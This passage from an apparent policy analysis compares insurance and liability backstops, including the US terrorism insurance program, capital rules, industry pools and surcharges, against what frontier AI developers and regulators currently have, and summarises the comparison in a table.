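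The surcharge is the same percentage for every customer. A stadium that hired guards and installed barriers pays the same rate as one that did nothing, and so does a warehouse that terrorists are unlikely to attack. The surcharge recovers the government's money after all except the largest attacks, but it gives nobody a reason to take more care. Private insurers can charge different prices for different buildings, but they have less reason to set those prices accurately because the government covers losses above their share for free.

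This may be a reasonable choice for terrorism, because a stadium's owner can make an attack less deadly but has little influence over whether terrorists want to attack. The program's main purpose was to make insurance available, and it seems to have done that. The share of companies buying terrorism cover rose from about a quarter in 2003 to around 60 percent within a few years. The government has never had to pay a claim, so nobody knows how well the recovery would work.

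A scheme like the US terrorism insurance program would be a much worse fit for AI developers, who decide how dangerous their models are and how thoroughly to test them. A surcharge on every business after an AI disaster would protect taxpayers but barely change the developer's incentives. A temporary backstop can also last for decades. Congress has renewed the terrorism program several times, and the 2019 renewal runs until the end of 2027.

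### Whether AI has what these designs need

All these designs depend on institutions or information that may not exist yet for AI. Bank regulators can estimate losses from past failures, and flood insurers have maps and claims records. AI evaluators can test what a model can do, but they can't turn the results into a reliable estimate of the yearly chance of disaster. This is a bigger obstacle for premiums than for capital rules or an industry pool, which can work with a rough estimate of the possible damage.

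The biggest technology companies can pay for large accidents, but a startup's wealth may be mostly expected future profits, which a disaster could wipe out. Requiring developers to set aside cash or issue something like bail-in bonds would help, but only if a government were willing to use them.

Inspection is less developed in AI than in banking or nuclear power. Government institutes and private evaluators test some models before release, often because the developer has agreed to let them. Bank supervisors don't need a bank's consent to inspect it, and they can see its records before it gets into trouble.

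Compared with these industries, AI oversight most lacks the power to block risky activity. An American nuclear plant can't operate without a licence and liability insurance, and regulators can close a weak bank. A frontier developer in the United States can release a model without any insurance against catastrophe, so an insurer can't stop the release by refusing cover. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government block dangerous models, but it isn't law.

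| Tool | Measurable risk | Assets to charge | An inspector | Power to refuse cover or operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital rules and bail-in | A rough estimate is enough | Shareholders' money and long-term bonds | Bank supervisors | Regulators can close the bank |
| Risk-priced premiums | Essential | Enough to pay the premium | Needed to set fair prices | Needed, or risky customers can go without insurance and still expect help |
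| Withdrawing public support | Enough to identify dangerous places or activities | None | Only to check who is eligible | Essential |
| Industry pool with peer inspection | A rough estimate is enough | Every member must be able to pay | Essential | Regulators can deny a licence |
| Surcharge after a disaster | Not needed | A large group of customers | Not needed | Not needed, but the charge does little to encourage care |
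| **Frontier AI today** | Partly: tests measure what models can do, but not the yearly chance of a disaster | Partly: the largest companies could pay for many accidents, but not the worst | Partly: outside testing often depends on the developer's consent | Mostly missing: governments can withhold contracts and subsidies, but American developers need no catastrophe insurance |
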